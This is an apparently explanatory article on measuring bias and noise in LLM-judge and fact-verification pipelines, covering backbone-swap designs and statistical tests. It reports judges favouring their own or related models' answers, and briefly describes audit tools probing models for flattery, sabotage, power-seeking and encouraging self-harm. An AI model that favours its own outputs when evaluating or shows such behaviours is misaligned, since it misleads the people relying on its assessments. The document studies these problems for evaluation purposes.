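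judge's score = judge's leniency + b × human score + self-bias + family bias

where b measures how closely a judge's scores follow the human ones. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers by its relatives. If people rate two answers equally and the judge consistently gives its own a higher score, the difference goes into self-bias.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias. The Llama and Mistral models showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than their quality warranted. The effects were small in absolute terms, but so were the differences between systems. Most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as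 large as the bias.

A model's self-bias when judging overall quality can be a misleading guide to its self-bias when checking factual support. Faithfulness is the quality closest to factual support, and Llama 3 8B was much more biased against itself on faithfulness than on the other qualities. Mistral Large showed more self-bias on faithfulness than it usually did, while the self-bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out on correctness instead.

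The human scores are a weak point. Chance-corrected agreement between the raters averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If noisy human scores miss part of a strong model's real advantage, the regression can count that advantage as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and got similar results when they replaced the human scores with ratings from unrelated models. That is reassuring, but those models may share some of the judges' preferences.

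### When self-preference tracks real quality

Questions with a single correct answer avoid noisy ratings. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judge models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in maths, factual knowledge and coding. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. On 500 maths problems, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time.

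But when the same model's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases. Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong when the other is right. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 comparisons where only one answer is correct. If it chooses its own answer in all 96, and in 3 of the remaining 4, then 96 of its 99 choices for itself (97%) are right, but it has missed 3 of its 4 mistakes.

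Even that 86% need not be self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions where the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model:

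surplus = probability of voting for its own worse answer − probability of voting for another model's worse answer

Across reruns of four earlier studies, votes for other models' bad answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. In 44% of the experiments the surplus was zero or negative. Some results from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, show how misleading the uncorrected number can be:

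| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The smallest of the three Qwen judges looks the most biased, but it chooses bad answers at about the rate expected by chance, whether they are its own or another model's. The largest chooses its own bad answers least often, but favours them most relative to other models' bad answers. Weak judgment therefore explains much but not all of the effect in these experiments.

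On a multiple-choice reading test, which is closer to checking a claim against a page, two of the three judges had surpluses of −6.5 and −7.6 points, and the third, Llama 4 Scout, had a surplus of +6.5. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before choosing, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit once they used their control.

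### Familiar style

A surplus can come from shared errors or from style, and isolating style requires a separate experiment. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so a judge with no preference scores zero. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

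Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Readers may therefore favour formatting slightly, but most of the judges favour it far more. If GPT-4o replaced Gemini as the judge, a system that formats heavily would lose an advantage, whether or not it was related to Gemini. In a difference-in-differences test, a Gemini system that formats more than its rivals would show an excess caused by its formatting rather than its family. On 50 pairs of answers by Gemini and Claude, Soumik found that judges did not consistently prefer their own family's answers.

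An answer's style matters less in a pipeline that splits answers into claims, because the parser removes headings and bullet points and often rewrites each claim as a full sentence. In SourceCheckup, for example, the verifier read Claude's claims only after GPT-4 had extracted them. Some of the original wording can survive, but the verifier sees less of the style than the judges in FACTS Grounding, which read the whole answer.

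### Errors that unrelated models share

Splitting an answer into claims does nothing about errors that the backbone shares with the system, and those don't stop at the boundaries of a company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. The basic measure of similarity compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with what chance would produce:

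similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they actually agree in this way on 84%, the similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong option and how confident they are.

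Nine judges, all from 2024, then marked answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. The pattern also held beyond model families. After controlling for each model's accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges.

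These results are correlations, and the judges had neither an answer key nor a source page. When a verifier has the page, the errors it shares with other models are more likely to be misreadings, such as overlooking the "two copies" in the iron example. No experiment here measures how much having the page reduces the bias.

Choosing a backbone from a company with no system in the test only partly solves the problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because different companies' models are trained on overlapping data. The difference-in-differences test has the same weakness. If backbone B misses some of the same errors as A, both will accept the same false claims from A's system, and subtracting one score from the other will cancel those errors out, so the test won't detect them.

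## How should a test that swaps the model be designed?

A *backbone swap* replaces the backbone model at one or more stages of a pipeline and holds everything else fixed. Keeping the rest fixed takes some preparation because web pages change, providers update and retire models, and many systems answer the same question differently each time. Simply rerunning an old test with a new backbone therefore changes several things at once.

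### Save one full run, then repeat it

Before the swap, the evaluator needs a complete record of one run: the questions, the evaluated systems' answers, the extracted claims, the verdicts and the text of every source. The source text should be saved exactly as the verifier received it, after any clean-up or cutting, rather than only as links, because the pages may change. The record should also contain the prompts, the settings and the dated version of each model, such as gpt-4-1106-preview, because "GPT-4" can refer to several models.

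The next step is to run the original backbone again on the saved material. The score will probably change a little, and a new backbone has to change it by more than that for the difference to be meaningful. The size of the change between repeat runs depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had an LLM judge score 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of each answer's scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0.

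How much scores vary between runs also depends on the model. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had Claude models and GPT-5 score 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models, Sonnet 4 in particular, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot. So the evaluator should do repeat runs with both the old and the new backbone.

Measuring the variation in single verdicts takes many reruns. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 50 trials for each judge and question, and a judge had to prefer the same answer in at least 33 of them to rule out a coin flip at the usual 5% level. An overall support rate needs fewer reruns, because random changes across hundreds of claims mostly cancel out. Reruns reduce only random variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the effect of choosing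 a particular model stays the same however often that model runs.

Without a baseline from plain reruns, a model swap is hard to interpret. In the grading experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, changing the model reversed 4.1% of the verdicts on average. Changing only the reasoning effort, which had no systematic effect on accuracy or leniency, reversed 2.0%. Up to about half of the reversals in a model swap could therefore be ordinary variation. Rerunning the same model with the same settings would measure the actual share.

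### Swapping one stage

| Stage to swap | Keep fixed | Run again | Compare scores for the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Questions, answers, claims, source text | Verifier | Claim and source |
| Parser | Questions, answers, source text | Parser, then the original verifier | Answer |
| Question generator | Source documents | Every stage, including the evaluated systems | Document |

The verifier is the easiest stage to test because the old and new verifiers judge the same claims. The evaluator can list the claims on which they disagree and read them.

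After a parser swap, the claims no longer match one to one. One parser may extract five claims from an answer and the other eight, so the evaluator compares each answer's support rate and number of claims. Pipelines that search the web for each claim, such as SAFE, have no saved evidence for the new claims, so the evaluator should search for both claim lists at the same time or restrict both searches to a saved collection of pages.

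Swapping the question generator requires collecting new answers, because the saved ones respond to the old questions. If generator A produces a question about how many men with the iron-overload variant become ill and generator B produces one about treatment, an answer to one can't be reused for the other. The two questions share only their source page, so the evaluator can compare each system's scores on A's and B's questions from the same page. This controls for differences between topics and websites, but not between individual questions.

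The new answers also add the evaluated systems' own variation, which the baseline for this swap has to include. The original generator should therefore write a second set of questions from the same pages, and the systems should answer those too. It's best to collect all the answers within the same few days, in shuffled order, in case a system or the web changes in between.

### Four pipelines or eight?

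Three stages and two models, A and B, give eight possible pipelines. Each can be written as three letters, for the generator, parser and verifier in that order, so AAA is the original. Swapping one stage at a time takes four pipelines (AAA, BAA, ABA and AAB), while a full crossing runs all eight.

The smaller design correctly predicts the other four pipelines' results only if the effects are additive. In the following invented case, they aren't. Of the 100 sentences in the saved answers, 60 state one supported fact, 20 state one unsupported fact, and 20 combine one of each. Parser A splits the combined sentences, while parser B leaves them whole. Verifier A accepts a claim only if the source supports all of it, while verifier B also accepts partly supported claims. Neither verifier makes any other mistakes.

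| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Parser A | 80 of 120 claims, 66.7% | 80 of 120 claims, 66.7% |
| Parser B | 60 of 100 claims, 60.0% | 80 of 100 claims, 80.0% |

Swapping only the verifier changes nothing, because parser A leaves no partly supported claims for the verifiers to disagree about. Swapping only the parser lowers the score by 6.7 points. An evaluator who saw just these results would expect 60% after moving both stages to model B, but would get 80%. The missing 20 points are the *interaction* between parser and verifier:

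interaction = (80.0 − 60.0) − (66.7 − 66.7) = 20 points

A full crossing needs no more answers from the evaluated systems than the smaller design, since both use two sets of questions. It requires four claim lists per system instead of three, and eight sets of verdicts instead of four. This adds little to the total cost if the evaluated systems are expensive agents, but nearly doubles it in a pipeline like SourceCheckup, where verdicts make up most of the model runs.

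The number of pipelines also grows quickly as models are added. Three models need 27 pipelines for a full crossing and seven for single swaps. A reasonable compromise is to cross the parser with the verifier, since the verifier works directly on the parser's output, and to swap the generator separately. That takes five pipelines with two models and 11 with three. Another option is to add BBB to the four single-swap pipelines. If its score is far from the AAA score plus the sum of the separate effects, at least two of the roles interact, but BBB alone doesn't show which.

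### ValueFlow's 24 judges

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026), a study of how opinions spread through groups of AI agents, tested every combination of four factors in one stage, the judge. The judge reads a yes-or-no question, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities, and rates from 0 to 10 how far an agent's answer leans towards yes. Two backbones (GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B), three temperatures, two wordings of the question and two wordings of the answer gave 24 versions of the judge, which all rated the same 1,120 question-answer pairs.

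The rating was the same across all 24 versions for 27.0% of the pairs, and the median standard deviation across versions was 0.58 points. Rewording the question changed a rating by an average of 0.46 points, and rewording the answer changed it by 0.55. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed it by 0.09.

For the backbone swap, however, Liu and colleagues report only a rank correlation of 0.86. (One appendix describes this as agreement between the judges' ratings, and another as agreement between two rankings of the study's 56 values.) One backbone could still give higher ratings than the other, and the standard deviation of 0.58 is compatible with a shift of almost 1.2 points. If one backbone rated a pair *d* points higher than the other in all 12 matched versions and nothing else varied, the standard deviation would be *d*/2.

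The design could also show whether rewording affects one backbone more than the other, but the published breakdown covers each factor only separately. Anyone who runs a crossed test should publish the average score for every combination of factors.

### Keep the prompt or retune it?

Developers usually write a prompt while testing it on one model. They add instructions to prevent that model's mistakes, but another model may not need those instructions or may misread them.

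Keeping the prompt unchanged shows what happens when a team puts a new model into an existing pipeline, for example because its provider is about to retire the old one. Retuning the prompt for each model shows how much the models still differ when each has a prompt that suits it, which is more useful for choosing a model for a new pipeline.

In *Bloom*, Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judges' scores for 40 saved transcripts with labels the researchers had assigned by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with those labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. But the researchers had refined the prompts by studying these two models' failures, and they say this probably helped the two models. GPT-5 might have done better with prompts refined on its own failures.

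Prompt effects can be much larger than run-to-run variation, and they don't carry over reliably to other models. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of tool-using agents, replacing a structured scoring guide with a one-sentence instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement with the reference labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Changing the temperature moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. The size of the prompt effect changed with a different judge and evaluated model, and on hard questions its direction changed too.

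A single shared prompt can therefore give a misleading ranking of backbones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models rate the toxicity of sentences, using 12 combinations of prompt and rating scale. GLM-5.3 matched human ratings best in four combinations but ranked ninth in two others.

Retuning has to be fair as well. Each model should get the same number of tuning attempts, on items that are not in the final test. The definition of support must also stay the same. If the new prompt allows model B to accept partial support, the pipeline measures something different.

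Running B with both A's prompt and a prompt tuned for B separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model. Suppose A scores 70%, and B scores 61% with A's prompt and 67% with its own. Then six points of the nine-point gap came from a prompt that didn't suit B, and three remain after retuning.

### What to log

| Log for each backbone | What it can explain |
|---|---|
| Invalid outputs | A lower score, if the pipeline counts unreadable verdicts as "unsupported" |
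| Refusals | Missing verdicts on particular topics, such as overdoses |
| Truncated sources | Rejected claims whose support was in the part of the page that the verifier never received |
| Claims per answer | A different denominator, and a higher or lower response-level rate |
| Fallback rules | Verdicts that came from the software and not from the model |

Models can differ greatly in how often they refuse to rate transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, most of them about hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. The researchers averaged the two judges' ratings, used a single rating if only one judge gave one, and dropped transcripts that had none. This rule is sensible, but it makes scores on dangerous topics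 depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol were stricter than Opus, those topics would look worse for that reason alone.

A fallback verdict looks the same as a real one in a results file, so the log should mark it and keep the raw output. The debate experiment by Yang and colleagues replaced any unreadable verdict after the first round with the judge's previous one, which would look as if the judge had chosen not to change its verdict. They compared single judges using only the items on which both gave readable verdicts. That removes the effect of the fallback rule, but the excluded items may be unusually hard. Reporting the score on the shared items, the score on all items and the number of items behind each is safer.

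### Planting errors

A swap shows whether two backbones give different results, but not which one is more accurate. Human labels can settle that. A cheaper check is to change the material in a way that has a known effect and see whether the score changes as expected.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 questions from Google searches, with reference answers mostly from Wikipedia, and made five versions of each answer, from fully correct to mostly wrong. An LLM first paraphrased each reference answer. A conventional program then marked the factual details, leaving out any that shared words with the question. The LLM ranked the remaining details by importance, and the program divided the most important ones (the top 80%, for instance) into four groups. Finally, the LLM replaced the groups with plausible errors one after another, so each version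 contained more errors than the last.

In an answer about American independence, the date July 4, 1776 first became August 5, 1776. The year then changed to 1781, and in the last version the colonies escaped Spanish rule instead of British.

The researchers tested three kinds of scorer, using models from 2024 and early 2025. The first was an LLM judge that compared the whole answer with the reference and scored the answer from 1 to 5. The second was RAGAS, a pipeline that splits both texts into claims and compares them. The third was a variant in which an LLM splits the texts and a small, fixed entailment model checks the claims. The score should fall as errors increase, so a correlation closer to −1 is better.

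| Scorer | Model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, weakest of six | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Judge, strongest of six | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| LLM splits, fixed checker | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| LLM splits, fixed checker | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

The last two rows compare two parsers with the same verifier. Changing the parser made almost no difference to how well the scores tracked the errors, though the scores themselves could still differ.

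Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that pipelines track errors better than judges do. Llama 3.3 70B gives the cleanest comparison because it served as both a parser and a judge, and it did better as a parser. The judges' coarse scale may explain part of their disadvantage, because the two worst versions of an answer can both deserve the lowest score.

LLM-made errors could be poor imitations of real ones. To check this, two people compared LLM-made errors with an expert's versions for 20 questions, without knowing which were which. The researchers counted 82.5% of the 80 pairs with errors as ties. But the two people agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.11), so the result is only mildly reassuring.

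The same idea works for support rates. Suppose an evaluator has 200 claims that the sources clearly support and changes a detail in 50 of them, for example 28.4% to 48.2%, so that the source contradicts it. The true support rate falls from 100% to 75%. The expected fall in the observed rate is

observed fall = (Se + Sp − 1) × 25 points

The score from the lenient verifier in the earlier examples (Se 0.95, Sp 0.90) would drop by 21.3 points, and the score from the strict one (Se 0.85, Sp 0.97) by 20.5. Dividing the drop by the share of changed claims gives Youden's index for this kind of error. A verifier may detect changed numbers but not missing conditions, so it helps to plant several kinds of error and report the results for each separately.

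Planting the errors in the answers instead of the claims also tests the parser. If the score falls less than it did with errors in the claims, the parser may be skipping the altered facts or correcting them.

Another test pairs each claim with the source pages from a different question. Almost none of the claims should be supported by these pages, so the share that the verifier still marks as supported is its false acceptance rate. Pages on the same disease make the test harder than random pages do. The number of pages per claim should stay the same. A verifier that accepts many true claims in this test may be relying on its own knowledge instead of the pages.

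The evaluator also needs a control in which the score should not change, such as a careful paraphrase of each claim. Gharsallah and colleagues propose adding changes that leave the facts intact as a next step for their own method. They cite earlier work in which empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores from small specialised checkers.

### Swaps in automated behaviour audits

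Bloom, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, looks for behaviours such as flattery or sabotage. It uses one or more models to write scenarios, play the user in conversations with the evaluated model, and score the transcripts.

Gupta and colleagues swapped models in a case where they knew in advance which one should show more of a behaviour. They instructed a Claude model to show one of ten odd behaviours and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The Bloom pipeline clearly separated the two versions for nine of the behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model already showed.

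For three of the behaviours, they then kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and had four models play the user. In one of these behaviours, the tested model grew more and more cheerful during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the user, the two versions differed by about one point on the ten-point scale, compared with about six for the other models. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 as the user could easily have missed this behaviour, although it was certainly present.

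In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) crossed two roles in Bloom while testing whether they could get a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to encourage self-harm. The scores measure how strongly the behaviour appeared, as a percentage of the maximum.

| | Gemma 4 judges | Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 writes the scenarios and plays the user | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the scenarios and plays the user | 97.7% | 89.6% |

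Starting from Gemma in both roles, changing the judge lowers the score by 3.5 points and changing the writer lowers it by 1.8. If these effects simply added, changing both would give 94.2%, but the actual score is 89.6%, an interaction of −4.6 points. Based on the published standard errors, the interaction has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the four scores are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A ceiling effect is more plausible, since scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show with Gemma.

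Skapars and Manino also had Sonnet rescore saved transcripts from eight methods of drawing out the behaviour. For some methods, they had made several attempts per scenario and used Gemma's scores to help choose which one to keep. One of these, TokenBias, fell from 64.7% under Gemma to 44.9% under Sonnet, and its lead over Bloom's standard method shrank from 13.7 points to 0.6. Selection can't explain the whole drop, because the standard method went through the same selection and lost only 6.7 points. Still, transcripts that score high under one judge will tend to score lower under another, so a swap test should not select its items using either backbone's scores.

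Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool for broader audits, used a larger crossed design. For each evaluated model, two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios, and three judge models each scored all 362 transcripts, producing 1,086 scores. GPT-5.1 was both an auditor and a judge, and several evaluated models were also from OpenAI, so the data could show whether GPT-5.1 treats related models differently. But Anthropic published only averages over all six combinations of auditor and judge.

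## Which statistics separate a real shift from noise?

Suppose backbones A and B check the same 1,000 saved claims.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 610 | 90 |
| A rejects | 30 | 270 |

They agree on 880 claims, or 88%. A's support rate is 70% and B's is 64%, and the whole 6-point shift comes from the 120 claims on which they disagree. *McNemar's test* uses only those. If neither backbone were more lenient, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, so the expected split would be 60–60. With b claims that only A accepts and c claims that only B accepts,

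statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 120 = 30

Chance alone pushes this number above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 30 is very strong evidence of a shift. (With few disagreements, an exact version of the test works out how often coin tosses would give such a lopsided split.) The 95% interval for the shift is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 6.0 ± 2.1 points

or about 3.9 to 8.1 points.

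If the disagreements had split 60–60, the agreement rate would still be 88%, but the shift would be zero.

Comparing verdicts on the same claims also gives a more precise estimate. If A and B had checked separate samples of 1,000 claims each, the interval would be about twice as wide, running from 1.9 to 10.1 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for two models that answer the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. The same reasoning applies to two verifiers.

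### Claims from one answer are not independent

The interval above treats the 1,000 claims as separate pieces of evidence, but errors within one answer tend to go together. With m claims per answer, and a correlation r between the A-minus-B differences of any two claims in one answer, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With six claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3, clustering inflates the variance by a factor of 2.5. The interval widens by a factor of √2.5, to about 2.7 to 9.3 points. It still excludes zero, but the interval for a smaller shift might not. A 75–45 split gives a McNemar statistic of 7.5, but dividing by 2.5 reduces it to 3.0, below the 3.84 cutoff.

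The size of the correction varies widely between benchmarks. Miller computed standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) with and without it. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected error was 3.05 times as large, so the benchmark is about as precise as 1,000 independent questions would be. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

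Resampling whole questions avoids estimating the correlation. The evaluator draws questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, keeping all of each question's claims and both backbones' verdicts. The evaluator then computes the shift on this new sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes this kind of resampling.

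The method also works where McNemar's test doesn't, such as after a parser swap, because it needs only a support rate for each question, not matching claims. It also handles the response-level rate without a new formula. If a generator wrote several questions from each page, or the swap replaced the generator, the evaluator should resample pages rather than questions.

A good way to check the procedure is to apply it where the true difference is zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked 40 versions of two models the same questions twice, with six paraphrases of each question, and resampled whole questions to compute 95% intervals. In one set of questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than it needs, the intervals excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, exactly the 5% expected by chance. Repeat runs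 of an unchanged backbone allow the same check. If far more than 5% of the intervals exclude zero, they are too narrow.

Kaplan also reports the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the example with 1,000 claims, the corrected standard error is 1.7 points, so the test would often miss shifts below 4.8 points. Halving that limit takes four times as many questions.

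### Does the swap change the gap between systems?

The evaluator has to test the *interaction* between backbone and system to detect differential bias. This interaction is the difference-in-differences from the self-preference test, with an interval around it.

To find out whether changing the model in the pipeline affects two systems differently, evaluators should test the difference between the two score changes, because testing each system separately can mislead. Suppose replacing model A with model B lowers system 1's score by 6 points and system 2's by 2, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. In separate tests at the 5% level, system 1's drop is significant and system 2's is not. But the drops differ by 4 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 if the estimates are independent, so the difference between them is not significant at that level.

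| | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 6 points | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| System 2 | 2 points | −1.3 to 5.3 |
| Difference | 4 points | −0.7 to 8.7 |

The first shift is significant and the second isn't, but the data don't show that the two differ. The third interval is the widest because it combines the uncertainty of both shifts. If both systems answered the same questions, resampling the questions for both together may narrow it.

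*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that contain a clear interaction. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 had the highest average scores.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
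| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |

Four judges score Gemini slightly higher than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 scores itself much higher than Gemini. Changing the judge from Claude to GPT-5.2 moves the gap between the two models by 0.66 points. Combining the published intervals as if the four scores were independent gives a margin of error of about 0.24, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

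With many systems and backbones, a permutation test can check all the interactions of one kind together. It shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show an effect as large as the real one. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of models from 2024, each judging all four families' answers. A commonly used measure of family bias turned out to track the quality of the answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers then held the family that wrote the answer fixed and compared judges. All four families still favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0002. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.)

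Ordinary shrinkage can also cause a significant interaction, so finding one doesn't prove favouritism. A comparison can also be wrong even when its interval is narrow. In additional tests on law and engineering questions, Fiedler found a case where one judge overrated Gemma 3 but scored Qwen 2.5 about right. The whole interval for the difference between the two systems lay above the true value.

### What a rank correlation can hide

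Evaluators often summarize a swap with a rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards. Spearman's version, for n systems whose ranks change by d places each, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation gives a change at the top no more weight than a change in the middle. In the MT-Bench data, the rankings by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a correlation of 0.9 with the average ranking of all five judges, but GPT-5.2 swaps first and second place, while Claude swaps second and third. The ranking by Qwen 2.5 7B has a correlation of only 0.3, yet it has the same winner as the average ranking. A change of winner is even easier to miss with more systems. If only the top two of 20 systems trade places, the correlation is still above 0.998.

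With little extra work, the evaluator can record which system comes first in each resample of the questions. If a system wins in 95% of the resamples with one backbone and 10% with the other, swapping the backbone has changed the winner. If it wins in about half of them with both, the results don't separate the leaders with either backbone.

Many pipelines select a group, such as the best 30%, and a correlation is a poor measure of how much that group changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three open-weight judges score machine-learning research proposals. Between Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, Kendall's tau was 0.61, and 37% of the top 30% changed. Some of that turnover was noise. The researchers also ran each version twice, and changing the version added 12 percentage points to the average turnover between repeat runs of the same version.

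In the same study, Mistral Small 3.2 scored proposals higher on average than version 3.1 did, but it gave 93% of them the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and all of its output was readable. Subtracting a constant from its scores would correct the average but couldn't restore the ranking. A plot of how often each score occurs would have immediately shown the problem, whereas the average alone suggests only that the new version is more lenient.

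### How to show that two backbones are interchangeable

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that a swap is harmless, because a small test often misses real differences. If A and B disagree on 24 of 200 claims, split 12–12, McNemar's statistic is zero. But with the same correlation within answers as before, the 95% interval for the difference still runs from −7.6 to +7.6 points.

*Equivalence testing* assumes the backbones differ unless the data show that they match. Before looking at the results, the evaluator chooses the largest acceptable shift, say 3 points in either direction. The backbones pass only if the whole confidence interval for the shift, usually the 90% interval, lies between −3 and +3. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests, one against each limit, at the 5% level.

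| Disagreements | Shift | 90% interval | Within ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–12 on 200 claims | 0 | −6.4 to +6.4 | no |
| 60–60 on 1,000 claims | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 | yes |
| 90–30 on 1,000 claims | 6 | +3.2 to +8.8 | no |

The second test passes narrowly, and only because the split happened to be exactly even. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero, the evaluator would need about 2,900 claims, or about 6,400 for a tolerance of 2 points. These are large samples, but swapping the verifier on saved answers requires no new answers or human labels.

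The tolerance should depend on what the scores are for. If the leading systems are 2 points apart, a tolerance of 3 is too large. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a model can replace a human annotator, sets the tolerance at a fraction of the natural variation among annotators, such as 0.5 or 0.8. This bases the tolerance on a level of variation people already accept, but careless annotators increase that variation and make the test easier to pass.

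*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used both kinds of test to check that stylistic edits to answers had not changed their quality. People rated 250 pairs of answers on several criteria, using a five-point scale where 3 meant no difference. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from 3, but the researchers didn't treat this as proof that quality was unchanged. They also ran an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.30 points on either side of 3, set in advance, and all eight averages passed.

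Choosing the limit after seeing the data weakens a claim of equivalence, since some limit will always be wide enough to include the result. Zhang and Yang tested whether giving the old and new judges the same facts about each proposal brought their scores closer together. They estimated an effect of 0.06 standard deviations and could rule out effects of 0.143 or more. Because they derived that limit from the data, they call it an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence.

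A better verifier can fail an equivalence test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers two versions of a test that compares models with human annotators. In the standard version, a model passes if it doesn't reduce the annotators' agreement by more than a set margin. In the second, a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. The second version is the relevant one for a leaderboard that mixes old and new scores, because even an improved verifier makes those scores incomparable.

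Passing the equivalence test on the average shift isn't enough for comparing systems, because a backbone could add 5 points to one system and take 5 from another, for an average shift of zero. Zhang and Yang found opposite shifts like these for weak and strong proposals. On average, Gemma 4 was 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, and the interval included zero. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The evaluator should therefore also test the interaction between backbone and system for equivalence, with a tolerance smaller than the gaps between systems that matter.

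### Where does the variation come from?

In a crossed test, every backbone scores every system on every question, so the evaluator can divide the variation in the scores into *variance components*.

| Component | What it means | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| System | Some systems score higher on average | This is what the test is meant to measure |
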